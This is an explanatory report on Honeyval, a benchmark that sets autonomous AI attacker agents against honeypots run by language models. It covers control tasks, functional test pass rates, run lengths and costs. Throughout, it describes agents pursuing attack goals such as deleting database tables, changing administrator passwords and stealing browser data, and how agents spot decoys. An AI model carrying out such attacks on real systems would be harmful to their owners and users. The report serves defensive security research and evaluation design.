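# Control tasks in security evaluations of AI agents: checking the simulated service and the attacker

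## Honeypots, attacker agents and experimental controls

Security researchers now test defences by having an AI system attack them. In one kind of test, a language model working towards a goal without human help attacks a simulated service, a program that generates plausible responses with no real application behind it. Researchers draw their conclusions from this run, called the main task. Control tasks are separate runs that test one side alone. The simulated service is given harmless requests with known correct responses, and the attacker is given real applications with and without an exploitable flaw. "Control" here means a comparison that lets researchers interpret another result, not control of an AI system.

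A honeypot is a decoy system that lures attackers so that the defender can detect and study them. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 78.5 requests per run against honeypots operated by a language model. Suppose that an attacker agent sends 80 requests to one of these honeypots and then stops without having stolen anything. The agent has spent effort on a fake and left the defender 80 requests to study. The absence of a theft is not evidence that the honeypot worked, because the honeypots in that evaluation have no access to system resources and no attacker can reach its goal on them. That leaves the length of the run, which has at least four possible explanations. The table pairs each explanation with a run that would test it (own reasoning; Vero and colleagues built all four kinds of target).

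| Explanation for the 80 requests | Extra run | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The decoy is convincing | The same agent against a crude, rule-based decoy | The agent reports the crude decoy as a honeypot, but not this one |
| The agent is incompetent | The same agent against a real application with an exploitable flaw | The agent fails there too |
| The decoy is so broken that the agent keeps probing its odd responses | Harmless requests with known correct responses, and no attacker | Many responses are wrong |
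| The agent is merely persistent | The same agent against a real application without the flaw | The agent sends about as many requests there |

Several of these can hold at once, so one extra run is seldom enough. Vero and colleagues compared several honeypot designs against one agent and found what looks like a case of a broken decoy prolonging an attack. The longest runs, averaging 130.2 requests, came from a decoy that passed the functional tests for only 28% of the applications, even though the agent reported it as a honeypot in 82% of runs. A simpler version of the decoy passed for 89% and drew an average of 82.2 requests. The pattern is not regular, however. Two decoys with even lower pass rates, 11% and 6%, drew fewer than 50 requests each, and the 130.2 average has a large standard deviation of 64.9. A request count is therefore a poor substitute for checking the decoy's responses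 directly.

Short runs are also hard to interpret. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) ask in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots built on language models, whether a brief session means the attacker spotted the decoy or only that the attack was too simple to go further. In one internet deployment they review, scanning scripts accounted for 99.2% of all activity.

### Attacker agents

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web request or a short script. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action. Vero and colleagues built a small agent with two tools, one for sending web requests and one for running Python scripts. They also used Claude Code and Gemini CLI, coding agents from Anthropic and Google, as attackers.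 The loop ends when the model reports success, gives up, reports a honeypot or reaches a limit on money, time or steps.

An agent can write a script that sends a batch of requests, so 80 requests may reflect 80 separate decisions or only a few (own reasoning). The agent's configuration consists of its model, prompt, tools and limits, and changing any of them can change the result.

Bridges and colleagues divide attackers into three classes: bots that run a fixed script, the agents just described, and skilled humans. They argue that honeypots built on language models are best suited to the agents. A convincing response makes little difference to a scripted bot, which cannot adapt to it, and a skilled human will probably see through any simulation. An agent chooses its next step based on the last response, so the quality of that response can change what it does.

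### Types of honeypot

Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, as Bridges and colleagues recount. A honeypot occupies an attacker who would otherwise be attacking a real machine. It also gives the defender a record of the attack that is not mixed with ordinary traffic.

Honeypot designers have long had to weigh realism against risk to the host. A low-interaction honeypot draws its responses from simple rules. This keeps the defender safe because there is little to break into, but an attacker soon exhausts the responses. Deutsche Telekom, the company behind the honeypot platform T-Pot, compares it to a film set where the street looks right until someone steps through a door and finds scaffolding. Default settings make such decoys even easier to recognise. Bridges and colleagues cite a study in which researchers wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots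 and used them to find more than 19,000 decoys on the internet.

A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system. It can hold an attacker's attention for much longer than a low-interaction one, because commands have real effects and the attacker finds what a real machine would contain. However, an attacker who takes it over may be able to move into the defender's actual network. Medium-interaction honeypots fall between the two, with some working functions and restrictions that limit the danger.

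LLM-powered honeypots use a large language model (LLM) to write their responses, and try to provide the realism without the risk. In the simple design that Vero and colleagues use for most of their experiments, a web server with no database or application code passes each request to the model, along with a description of the application and the whole exchange so far. The server then returns whatever the model writes, so an intruder has nothing to take over. *Galah*, an open-source web honeypot by the developer 0x4D31, applies the same idea to arbitrary web requests. The Honeynet Project (2024) described Galah's responses as relevant and "occasionally foolish" in the programme of its annual workshop.

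In promoting its own platform, Deutsche Telekom overstates its case when it writes that the effort and risks of high-interaction honeypots are now a thing of the past. Bridges and colleagues point out that a model can simulate a successful download without any traffic leaving the machine, which an attacker can notice from outside. Response times can also expose the decoy. An attacker can also target the model itself by flooding it with requests that the defender has to pay for.

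### An HTTP API and its specification

The decoys in Honeyval imitate backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and exchange data with other programs. Those programs reach a backend through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests it accepts. An HTTP API accepts requests over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. Each request has a method and a path. *LlamaRestTest* (2025), a paper on automated API testing, summarises the convention for methods: POST creates data, GET reads it, PUT updates it and DELETE deletes it. Developers call an address that accepts these requests an endpoint.

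One example is the shopping cart in EvilTester's practice shop for software testers. A POST request creates a cart and returns a token, a string that gives access to that cart. A client can then use the token in further requests to add a product, delete it or check out.

The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines a standard way of writing such an interface down, so that people and programs can use a service without seeing its source code. The result is a structured text file. Shortened to a single operation, a description of a cart service might look like this:

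```yaml
/carts/{cartId}:
  get:
    summary: Return the contents of a cart
    responses:
      '200':
        description: The cart and its items
      '404':
        description: No such cart for this customer
```

In the HTTP standard, the code 200 means "successful" and 404 means "not found". Real services follow much the same rule. For example, commercetools, which provides software for online shops, documents that a request for a cart returns 200 if it succeeds and a "not found" error if the cart does not exist or belongs to someone else.

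A tester who has the specification can judge a simulated service without knowing how it works inside. The tester asks for a cart that exists and one that does not, and compares the responses with the specification. The tester also checks whether responses are consistent across a sequence of requests. If a client adds two books and then asks for the cart, a correct service lists two books. A real application would normally look them up in its stored data, but a language model has to reconstruct them from the record of earlier requests. Failures at this step are common. Vero and colleagues found that when agents reported a honeypot, they often cited responses that conflicted with earlier requests.

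A specification of this kind describes what the service does for its users, and a program can match it and still be vulnerable to attack. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that supplied the applications for Honeyval, gives an example. The application is a calculator with one endpoint, which receives an arithmetic expression from a client and returns the result, or an error if the input is invalid. A language model wrote two programs for this specification. An honest user doing arithmetic would notice no difference between them, but one lets an outsider run commands on the server, while the other accepts only arithmetic.

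### Positive and negative controls

Laboratories have long used controls when a result has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a chemist tests well water with a reagent that changes colour when lead is present, and the colour does not change. The well may be clean, or the reagent may have spoiled. So the chemist repeats the test on two more samples. The positive control is known to contain lead. If its colour stays the same, the test cannot detect lead, and the earlier result does not show that the well is clean. The negative control is known to contain no lead. If its colour changes, the reagent is reacting to something else, and a colour change in the well water would not have been evidence of lead.

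The positive control for the attacker agent is a real, working version of the application with an exploitable flaw. The agent's goal is achievable on this version, and a program checks whether the agent achieves it. Vero and colleagues made deleting a database table the goal for their shopping-cart service. If an agent usually fails to do this on the flawed version, its 80 requests to the decoy are weak evidence of how the decoy would fare against a capable attacker.

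The negative control is a real, secure implementation of the same application, written so that the goal should be unreachable. A verified success on it would point to a flaw its developers missed or a fault in the verifying program. A long run on it would mean the agent keeps going whether or not there is anything to find. Vero and colleagues treat the two implementations as a single control task for the agent; the labels "positive" and "negative" are this report's own.

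Whether an application serves as a positive or negative control depends on what is being tested. When the test is whether the agent can tell a decoy from a real service, the secure and insecure implementations are both negative controls, because neither is a honeypot and any report of one is a false alarm. The crude rule-based decoy is then the positive control, though this is again my own reasoning. The agents in Honeyval identified the rule-based decoys at a very high rate, so their failure to report a better decoy is some evidence that they can't tell it from a real service.

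The comparison with the laboratory is weakest for the secure implementation, because testing alone cannot certify that a program is free of flaws, whereas a chemist can buy water of certified purity. In the benchmark paper, Vero and colleagues note that a successful attack guarantees that a program is insecure, while a set of failed attacks gives only an upper bound on its security. A program may withstand every attack its testers thought of and still have a flaw, which is why the definition of a secure implementation uses the word "should".

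The simulated service needs a different check, one that measures how accurate its responses are. A functional test suite does this by sending the service harmless requests with known correct responses. No attacker takes part, so a poor score cannot be caused by the attacker.

The controls are informative only if the agent and the honeypot keep the same configuration throughout. If a chemist runs the controls with a fresh bottle of reagent and tests the well water with an old one, the controls do not show whether the old reagent works. Vero and colleagues therefore do not adapt the agent to the kind of target it will meet, or the honeypot to the kind of client.

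### Validity

A measurement is valid here if it supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same measurement can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. A correct count of 80 requests is good evidence that the defender has 80 requests to study, but weak evidence that the decoy deceived the agent. It is no evidence that a real shopping-cart service would have resisted the same attack, because the decoy contained no database to damage.

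Repeating the experiment does not remove the problem, because an incompetent agent or a decoy that loses track of the cart can fail in every run and still produce steady averages. Vero and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and their average of 78.5 requests has a standard deviation of only 2.3. That small spread makes luck an unlikely explanation for the figure, but it does not rule out either fault.

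## The main task: an attacker agent against a simulated service

In Honeyval's main task, an attacker agent tries to break into a honeypot that a language model operates. The researchers record how many requests the agent sends, what the run costs each side and whether the agent reports a honeypot. Vero and colleagues presented Honeyval at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They designed it in response to the shortcomings of three common ways of testing such honeypots: sending a fixed list of commands and measuring how closely the responses resemble those of a real system, having people test the honeypot by hand, and putting it on the internet and waiting for attackers.

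### Four requirements

Vero and colleagues argue that these methods often fall short on scalability, reproducibility, representativeness and adaptability. Scalability means a developer can test each new version of a honeypot without much effort. Human testers make that expensive, so Honeyval uses AI agents as attackers. Reproducibility means another team can run the same test and compare results. A team can't repeat an internet deployment with the same attackers, whereas Honeyval keeps the applications, goals and agents the same.

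Representativeness means that the test resembles a practical attack. A fixed list of commands does not, because an attacker chooses each step in light of the last response. Honeyval gives the agent a goal and leaves the steps to the agent. Adaptability means that the test still works after someone changes the attacker or the honeypot. A defender can give a honeypot a new purpose by rewriting its prompt, but the new prompt may also make it worse at imitating the application. The two control tasks exist to catch damage of this kind on either side. (The examples of how each older method fails are own reasoning.)

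Honeyval meets some of these requirements better than others. It is reproducible only on average, since an agent behaves differently from run to run, and a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts (own reasoning). Its applications are also small. Vero and colleagues call for larger ones as attackers and defenders improve, and for versions that imitate command lines and other systems.

### Applications and goals

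Honeyval has 16 backend applications, which Vero and colleagues took from BAXBENCH with minimal changes. Each comes with four artifacts:

- a specification in the OpenAPI format
- a functional test suite, also from BAXBENCH
- a secure implementation
- an insecure implementation

Both implementations are Python programs. The main task uses only the specification, which both the agent and the honeypot receive. The other three artifacts are for the control tasks. Because all four describe or implement the same application, the agent can attack the honeypot and the two real versions with the same instructions and goal.

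Vero and colleagues assign each application one of four goals.

| Attacker's goal | Applications |
|---|---|
| Place a file on the server | Calculator, compiler service, process monitor, product catalogue |
| Delete a database table | Click counter, credit card store, forum, shopping cart, uptime monitor, wiki |
| Change the administrator's password | Login service, secret storage, invite-only registration |
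| Obtain data stored in users' browsers | Recipe site, product recommendations, warehouse overview |

On a real application, a program can check whether each of the four goals was achieved, for example by testing whether the table still exists, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own account to judge whether an attack worked.

### The path of one request

The agent's prompt contains the address of the service, the specification and the goal. The agent is also told that the application may be secure, and that it can give up once it is sure of this. The application may also be a honeypot, in which case the agent is told to report it and stop. An agent attacking the shopping cart might start by creating a cart, as a customer would.

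The agent's model writes a POST request for its web-request tool. The tool replaces the address in the request with the test service's address, so the request can't go anywhere else. The request goes to a hollow server, which is a web server with no application behind it. This server puts the request's body, headers, endpoint and other details into a structured text and passes it to the honeypot model.

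The honeypot model's prompt contains the specification and an instruction to work out the current state of the service from earlier requests. The model writes the content of a response, the content's format, a status code and any necessary headers. The hollow server extracts these parts from the model's text and sends them to the agent as an ordinary HTTP response.

The median response time ranged from 3.3 seconds for honeypots running on Gemini 3 Flash to 13.7 seconds for those on Claude Haiku 4.5. One rule-based honeypot in the same evaluation, which matches requests against fixed patterns, responded in under a millisecond.

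### Agents, honeypot models and limits

Vero and colleagues used four attacker agents. Two are versions of their own small agent, one running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model reasons in writing before each action. The other two are Gemini CLI and Claude Code, running on the same two models. Because each model runs in two programs, a reader can see how much the program matters.

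Five inexpensive models operate the honeypots: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Nano, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. As a baseline, Vero and colleagues wrote a rule-based mock of each application. The mocks expose the defender to about as little risk as the model-operated honeypots do, so comparing the two shows what a language model adds.

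The researchers repeated each experiment five times. With 16 applications, that makes 80 runs for each pairing of agent and honeypot model, or 1,600 runs for the 20 pairings, plus 320 against the mocks (own arithmetic). The agent and the honeypot could each spend up to 10 dollars per run, and the agent also had limits on steps and time. Typical runs cost much less, often under a dollar. If an agent reaches a limit, the request count doesn't show how long it would have continued (own reasoning).

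The agents are given the full specification, which many real attackers lack. Vero and colleagues checked how much this matters by running Gemini CLI with less information. Its total cost rose from $16.4 with the full specification to $20.8 with none and $25.5 with only the endpoint names, because it had to explore the service first. Its success rate against real, flawed applications barely changed. The specification seems to save this agent money more than it helps the attack succeed, though nobody has repeated the check with the other three agents.

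### Interaction length

The language-model honeypots received an average of 78.5 requests per run, compared with 30.7 for the rule-based mocks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each pairing, with the honeypots in the columns.

| Attacker agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT 5.4 Nano | Rule-based mock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9 ± 20.1 | 78.5 ± 16.1 | 62.2 ± 18.9 | 62.6 ± 28.7 | 92.5 ± 24.8 | 12.1 ± 4.6 |
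| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.7 ± 14.5 | 46.0 ± 16.5 | 70.1 ± 22.5 | 73.6 ± 11.4 | 63.6 ± 18.8 | 19.4 ± 4.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 82.6 ± 21.0 | 84.4 ± 9.6 | 82.0 ± 15.4 | 85.5 ± 7.7 | 92.0 ± 14.1 | 51.4 ± 8.5 |
| Claude Code | 82.7 ± 13.2 | 78.2 ± 29.8 | 96.8 ± 24.3 | 105.2 ± 18.4 | 115.6 ± 26.0 | 39.9 ± 8.2 |

In all 20 pairings, the agent sent more requests to the model-operated honeypot than to the mock, and the gap is larger than either standard deviation (own arithmetic). Vero and colleagues say their result agrees with earlier deployments of such honeypots on the internet.

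Part of the gap probably arises because the prompt instructed the agents to end the run when they recognised a mock, and they recognised the mocks at a very high rate. Without that instruction, they might have stayed longer on the mocks, and the advantage of the language models might then be smaller (own reasoning). The comparison supports the claim that these agents, with this prompt, stay longer on a honeypot that runs on a language model, but it does not give a ratio that would hold for other attackers.

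The program around the attacker's model also has a large effect on the number of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an average of 62.6 requests as a ReAct agent and 95.7 inside Claude Code. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 70.5 as a ReAct agent and 85.3 inside Gemini CLI. The coding agent sent more requests than the ReAct agent on the same model in nine of the ten comparisons (own arithmetic). Gemini CLI sent more requests to the crude mocks (51.4) than the ReAct agent on Sonnet sent to the Claude Haiku honeypot (46.0), so a defender who saw only those two numbers would wrongly pick the mocks as the more convincing decoy.

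Differences between the honeypot models are harder to interpret because many are smaller than the standard deviations. But averaged over the four agents, runs get longer as the honeypot model gets worse at imitating the application. Gemini 3 Flash passes the functional tests for 97.5% of applications and receives 70.4 requests per run, while GPT 5.4 Nano passes for 71.2% and receives 90.9. The other three models fall between these two, with more requests at each lower pass rate. This pattern does not hold exactly for any single agent, and the five models also differ in many ways other than accuracy, so the averages do not establish that errors prolong a run.

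### Running costs

A honeypot that runs on a language model costs its owner money with every request, so Vero and colleagues also compare what the two sides pay. For each pairing, they calculate a "cost advantage" by dividing the total cost of the agent's runs by the total cost of running the honeypot. A value of 2 means the attacker pays twice as much as the defender. The average is 3.5.

| Attacker agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT 5.4 Nano |
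|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 1.5 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 14.8 |

The defender pays more in four of the 20 pairings. Three of them involve the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash, which is very cheap to run, and the fourth is Gemini CLI against Claude Haiku 4.5. In the worst case, the honeypot costs about 3.6 times as much as the attack (a value of 0.28). One honeypot model, GPT 5.4 Nano, also raises the average a lot. Without it, the average falls to 2.2, which is also the median of all 20 values (own arithmetic).

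Attackers can choose their models too. If they all chose the cheapest agent in the table, only the Qwen and GPT honeypots would keep an advantage, and it would be small. That agent was the least successful of the four against real flaws, so attackers who chose it to save money would give up some skill.

Vero and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because the honeypot's design is wasteful. The hollow server sends the model the whole conversation so far with every new request. If all exchanges are equally long, the model reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them in a run of *n* requests. That comes to 3,240 for 80 requests and 12,880 for 160, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading (own arithmetic). Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill but do not change this pattern. An agent can avoid much of this rereading by writing one script that sends many requests, while the honeypot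 model has to process each request in a separate call.

The longer an attacker stays in a honeypot, the more each further request costs the defender. Vero and colleagues suggest storing responses for reuse and moving part of the record out of the model's input. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy system that already does something similar. Ordinary code handles repeated requests, and a small model on the defender's own hardware writes only the new material. The defender pays for the hardware but pays no per-request fee to a model provider.

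### Why no attack can succeed

The goals in Honeyval concern a file on a server, a table in a database, an administrator's password, or data in a browser. The honeypots have no access to system resources and contain none of these. The honeypot model may produce a response indicating that a table is gone, but an agent that then reports success is mistaken, because the table never existed.

The success rate on the honeypot is therefore certain to be zero for any attacker, even a program that sends random text. Claude Code reached its goal in 98.8% of runs on real applications with a flaw, and the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash did so in 58.8%, but both had a success rate of zero on the honeypots.

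A count of zero compromises can be informative when an attack could have succeeded. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that protects real, vulnerable web applications by diverting attackers to a copy. One attacker compromised 20 of 40 applications without the defence and none in 31 valid runs with it. This zero is evidence about the defence because the same attacker had succeeded without it, but Roh and colleagues warn that it does not show how close the attacker came. There may be no compromise whether the defence identifies the attacker on the sixth request or only after the attacker has tried an exploit on the real application. A Honeyval honeypot has nothing to compromise, so an attacker cannot come close at all.

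How a run ends is slightly more informative than the success count (own reasoning). An agent that wrongly claims success has probably believed the honeypot's responses. When an agent gives up, the main task cannot show whether it tried everything a skilled attacker would try or ran out of ideas after a few basic attempts.

### Length as a proxy for what the defender learns

Vero and colleagues measure length because an attacker that stays longer gives the defender more opportunity to study its tactics, capabilities and goals. This is reasonable for large differences in length, since a defender will usually learn more from 90 requests than from 12.

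A request count gives every request the same weight, but five requests that try unrelated ideas may reveal more to the defender than a script that tries 50 variations of one idea, which shows only one tactic (own reasoning). A count of distinct tactics would be closer to what the defender wants, though someone would first have to decide what makes two tactics distinct.

Runs can get longer for reasons the defender might not welcome. In one Honeyval experiment, Vero and colleagues added an instruction telling the honeypot model to assure suspected attackers that the application was secure. Mean run length rose from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, but the share of runs in which the agents reported a honeypot also rose, from 24% to 45%. Some of the extra requests may have been attempts to find out whether the service was real (own reasoning). A defender can learn from such requests how agents recognise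 decoys, but less about how those agents would attack a real shopping cart.

Wang and colleagues found a similar separation with different measures. They placed a decoy beside a real web application and recorded the share of the agent's actions that went to the decoy and how often the agent's claims of task completion relied on evidence from it. Of the four models tested, GPT-5.4 spent the smallest share of its actions on the decoy, 37.7%, but based the largest share of its completion claims on decoy evidence, 96.5%. GLM-5.3 spent 59.3% of its actions on the decoy and based 86.0% of its completion claims on decoy evidence. The agents could return to the real application at any time, so the share of actions is not equivalent to the length of a Honeyval run. Still, GPT-5.4's results are good evidence that time spent in a decoy does not measure how thoroughly the decoy has misled the agent.

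The quality of the responses also needs more than one measure. *ReconPotBench* (2026) tests honeypots that imitate a Linux command line, and scores the realism of single responses, their consistency over a conversation and their usefulness to an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the honeypot, came first for usefulness with a score of 3.24 but scored only 0.11 for consistency. Cowrie, a traditional honeypot without a language model, scored 0.66 for usefulness and 0.45 for consistency. An attacker looking for information might stay with the Claude honeypot, while one checking for contradictions might leave it sooner, so the length of a run would depend on what the attacker was doing (own reasoning).

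### Newer models

Honeyval's attackers run on models that were current in early 2026. In the revised version of November 2026, Vero and colleagues add a newer model, DiffusionGemma, but as a honeypot rather than an attacker. Gemini CLI sent it an average of 82.2 requests, almost the same as the 82.6 it sent Gemini 3 Flash. DiffusionGemma's median response time was much shorter, at 0.64 seconds against 2.55, so for this agent, at least, a faster honeypot did not produce longer runs.

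The revised version uses the same attackers as before, and no published Honeyval run appears to use a newer one. Roh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, and Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3, but in both evaluations the agents had a real application to attack, so the results cannot stand in for a Honeyval run. A stronger attacker might make fewer requests because it recognises the honeypot sooner and leaves, or more because it knows more ways to attack and stays longer (own reasoning).

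## Functional tests: does the simulated service behave like the real one?

In the main task, an attacker may keep going for a long time because the honeypot is convincing or because it is broken. Honeyval therefore also runs the application's functional test suite against each honeypot, without an attacker. The three older kinds of evaluation judge honeypots in other ways.

### Earlier ways of judging a decoy

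*LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) collected 138 Linux commands and a real system's output for each, then ran the commands against a honeypot with each of 13 language models. A response counted as a success if it scored above 0.4 on either of two similarity measures. One of these, Jaro-Winkler similarity, compares two strings character by character on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives extra credit for a shared beginning.

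That threshold is very low. All 13 models averaged more than 0.4 on Jaro-Winkler similarity, and the lowest average was 0.451. A response can also score well and still be wrong. The strings `{"quantity": 2}` and `{"quantity": 3}` have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of 0.97 (own arithmetic), but the second is wrong if the customer ordered two. An accurate response may also score badly against a stored one if the correct answer changes over time, as a list of running processes does from minute to minute (own reasoning).

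Similarity measures can still be useful. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which five computer science students graded more than 1,400 responses from GPT-3.5 and found 52% of them convincing. A measure that compared the meaning of the text rather than its characters strongly predicted the students' grades.

People can also test the decoy by attacking it. Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025), in *VelLMes*, randomly assigned 89 human attackers to either a real Ubuntu Linux system or one simulated by a language model. The attackers had to steal the key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being noticed, then say whether the system was real. About 30% of those with the simulated system thought it was real. The group with the real system serves as a control, because its answers show how often people mistake a real system for a decoy (own reasoning).

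A live deployment tests the service on whoever attacks it instead of on recruited attackers. Bridges and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues compared several honeypots on the internet for three weeks. Excluding simple scans, the best honeypot with a language model received an average of 5.83 commands per session, against 2.96 for the traditional honeypot Cowrie. The difference is statistically significant, but a gap of about three commands gives a developer little information about what to improve.

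These results are hard to compare because the studies used different models, commands and attackers, and because a share of people deceived cannot be converted into a similarity score or a number of commands. Bridges and colleagues found that many early papers did not cite or build on each other, and that no standard measures are widely used yet. They sort existing measures into believability, fidelity, the attacker's costs together with the intelligence gained, and the defender's costs. In their view, costs and intelligence show whether a honeypot succeeds, while believability and fidelity help explain why one fails to hold an attacker's attention.

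Even two runs of the same honeypot may not be comparable. Many honeypots imitate a Linux machine that nobody has described precisely. Vero and colleagues point out that the model then fills in the missing details, so the machine's files and programs can differ between runs. A tester also can't mark a list of files as wrong without an agreed list to check it against.

Sladić and colleagues came closer to functional testing with what they call unit tests for language models. These check simulations of a Linux command line, a database, a mail server and a web server, and had to allow for models that respond differently to the same input. Some models passed all of them, while no model in Honeyval passed every test. The two sets of tests cover different services, so these results don't show that the models Sladić and colleagues tested are better.

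### Building tests from a specification

Honeyval takes its tests from BAXBENCH, which Vero and colleagues built to find out whether language models can write correct and secure backends. BAXBENCH has 392 programming tasks, which pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks in six languages. Honeyval uses 16 of the applications.

Vero and colleagues wrote the tests by hand, using each application's OpenAPI specification. For every endpoint, the tests send valid requests, which the application should carry out, and invalid ones, which it should reject. One test for the calculator sends the expression 3 + 4 − 2 and checks that the result is 5. The researchers then checked the tests on solutions that people had reviewed.

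The same tests have to work for a program in any of the 14 frameworks, so they can't depend on how the code is written. They send HTTP requests and examine the responses. This is why Honeyval can reuse them for a honeypot, which has no application code (own reasoning).

Writing tests by hand is slow. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that generates new specifications, functional tests and attacks. Vero and colleagues mention it as one way to add applications to Honeyval.

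### A test that requires memory

A shop or forum has to remember earlier requests to respond correctly, while a calculator can handle each request on its own. A model that invents its responses is most likely to make mistakes when the service needs this memory. The table illustrates this with a short test for an imaginary stock service that is not part of BAXBENCH.

| Step | Request | Correct response | Possible mistake by a model |
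|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create an item: blue mug, quantity 2 | Success, with an identifier such as 17 | The identifier is missing or in the wrong field |
| 2 | Read item 17 | Blue mug, quantity 2 | A different item, or the wrong quantity |
| 3 | Delete item 17 | Success | An error saying that the item does not exist |
| 4 | Read item 17 | A "not found" error (404) | The blue mug again |

The service chooses the identifier, so the tester can't write down the expected response in advance. Instead, the test program takes the identifier from the response in step 1 and uses it in the later requests. A service that chose 5302 instead of 17 would still pass, whereas a comparison with stored text would count the different identifier as an error.

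Steps 2 and 4 send the same request, but the correct responses differ. A decoy that receives only the current request cannot determine which one to give (own reasoning). Honeyval includes a decoy with this weakness, from the existing honeypot framework Trapster, which gives its language model only the path of each request. Vero and colleagues expected it to do badly, and it passed the tests for only 11% of applications.

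The model in Honeyval's own honeypot receives the whole exchange, but it still has to use it correctly. Once a real application deletes the mug, it has no mug to return. But the model's input still contains two descriptions of the mug from steps 1 and 2, and the model has to give the deletion in step 3 priority over them (own reasoning).

Sladić and colleagues report that as an exchange gets longer, the model becomes more likely to forget parts of the history. Malhotra addresses this by keeping files in an ordinary data structure and adding the system's current state to the prompt, so the model has less to reconstruct.

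According to Bridges and colleagues, Guan and colleagues identified four kinds of fault in the responses of such honeypots: the model does not recognize the command, uses the wrong format, gives an incorrect or unbelievable response, or contradicts the history. A tester can often find a wrong format in a single response but needs at least two responses to find a contradiction.

### The pass rate

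In BAXBENCH, Vero and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes every functional test for its application. Honeyval reports the same measure, called pass@1, for honeypots:

pass rate = application runs in which every test passed ÷ all application runs

An application run is one attempt at one application's whole test suite. Each average covers 80 runs, with 16 applications tested five times each. The result of a single repetition can change only in steps of one sixteenth (6.25 percentage points), and the average of five repetitions only in steps of one eightieth (1.25 points). All five published averages are multiples of 1.25 points (own arithmetic). They usually would not be if applications received partial credit for passing some of their tests.

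The "1" means the model gets a single attempt. A programming benchmark can also allow several attempts and count a task as solved if any of them works. That scoring would be too lenient for a honeypot, because an attacker sees every response and a bad one can't be withdrawn (own reasoning).

The table gives the results for Honeyval's main honeypot prompt. The pass rates are means with standard deviations over the five repetitions. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The token count includes reasoning that the client never sees.

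| Honeypot model | Pass rate | Application runs passed, out of 80 (own arithmetic) | Median response time | Mean tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% ± 3.4 | 78 | 3.3 s | 213.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.3% ± 3.4 | 73 | 13.7 s | 549.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% ± 5.6 | 68 | 3.7 s | 454.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 76.2% ± 5.2 | 61 | 9.6 s | 291.7 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 71.2% ± 8.4 | 57 | 4.3 s | 89.2 |

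Gemini 3 Flash is clearly more accurate than GPT 5.4 Nano. The ranking of Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT 5.4 Nano is less certain, because only four application runs separate them and the gap is smaller than either standard deviation. A different set of applications could also change the scores, and repeating the tests on the same 16 applications does not show by how much.

All-or-nothing scoring can make a small error rate look large. Suppose each suite had ten tests and a model's errors were independent. A model that handled 96.7% of the tests correctly would then pass 71.2% of the suites, and one that handled 99.75% correctly would pass 97.5% (own arithmetic, with an invented number of tests). GPT 5.4 Nano may therefore respond correctly to the great majority of harmless requests. The same pass rate would also result if it got nearly everything wrong for a few applications and nothing wrong for the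 rest.

If the errors are rare and scattered, an attacker may never see one, but if they are concentrated in a few applications, the main-task runs on those applications use a broken decoy. An evaluator could check which is the case by listing the pass rate for each application, and could then compare the attacker's behaviour on the applications that passed with its behaviour on those that failed (own reasoning).

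### Speed

Response time affects how closely a decoy resembles a real service, but it has little effect on whether the decoy passes a functional test. A correct response that takes 13.7 seconds still passes unless the test program times out first. A small real application would normally respond in a fraction of a second (own reasoning). Vero and colleagues consider response time a key limitation of current models as honeypots.

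Models often reason before they respond, so much of the time goes into text that the client never receives. But the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the differences in response time, since GPT 5.4 Nano writes the fewest tokens and is slower than both Gemini models. The researchers reached all five models through online services, so the times also depend on the provider's hardware and the network (own reasoning).

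Writing more does not reliably make a model more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 produces more than twice as many tokens per response as Gemini 3 Flash and passes less often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard deviation of response length is 3,072.7 tokens, almost seven times the mean, so a few of its responses must be very long. A defender who looked only at the median time would miss the long waits they probably cause.

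### Accuracy and suspicion

Vero and colleagues treat passing the functional tests as a minimum. A honeypot's responses to ordinary requests should at least not reveal that it is a honeypot. Across the five models, they found no clear correlation between a honeypot's pass rate and how often agents reported it. For example, the ReAct agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the honeypot on GPT 5.4 Nano in 3% of runs and the more accurate one on Gemini 3 Flash in 9%.

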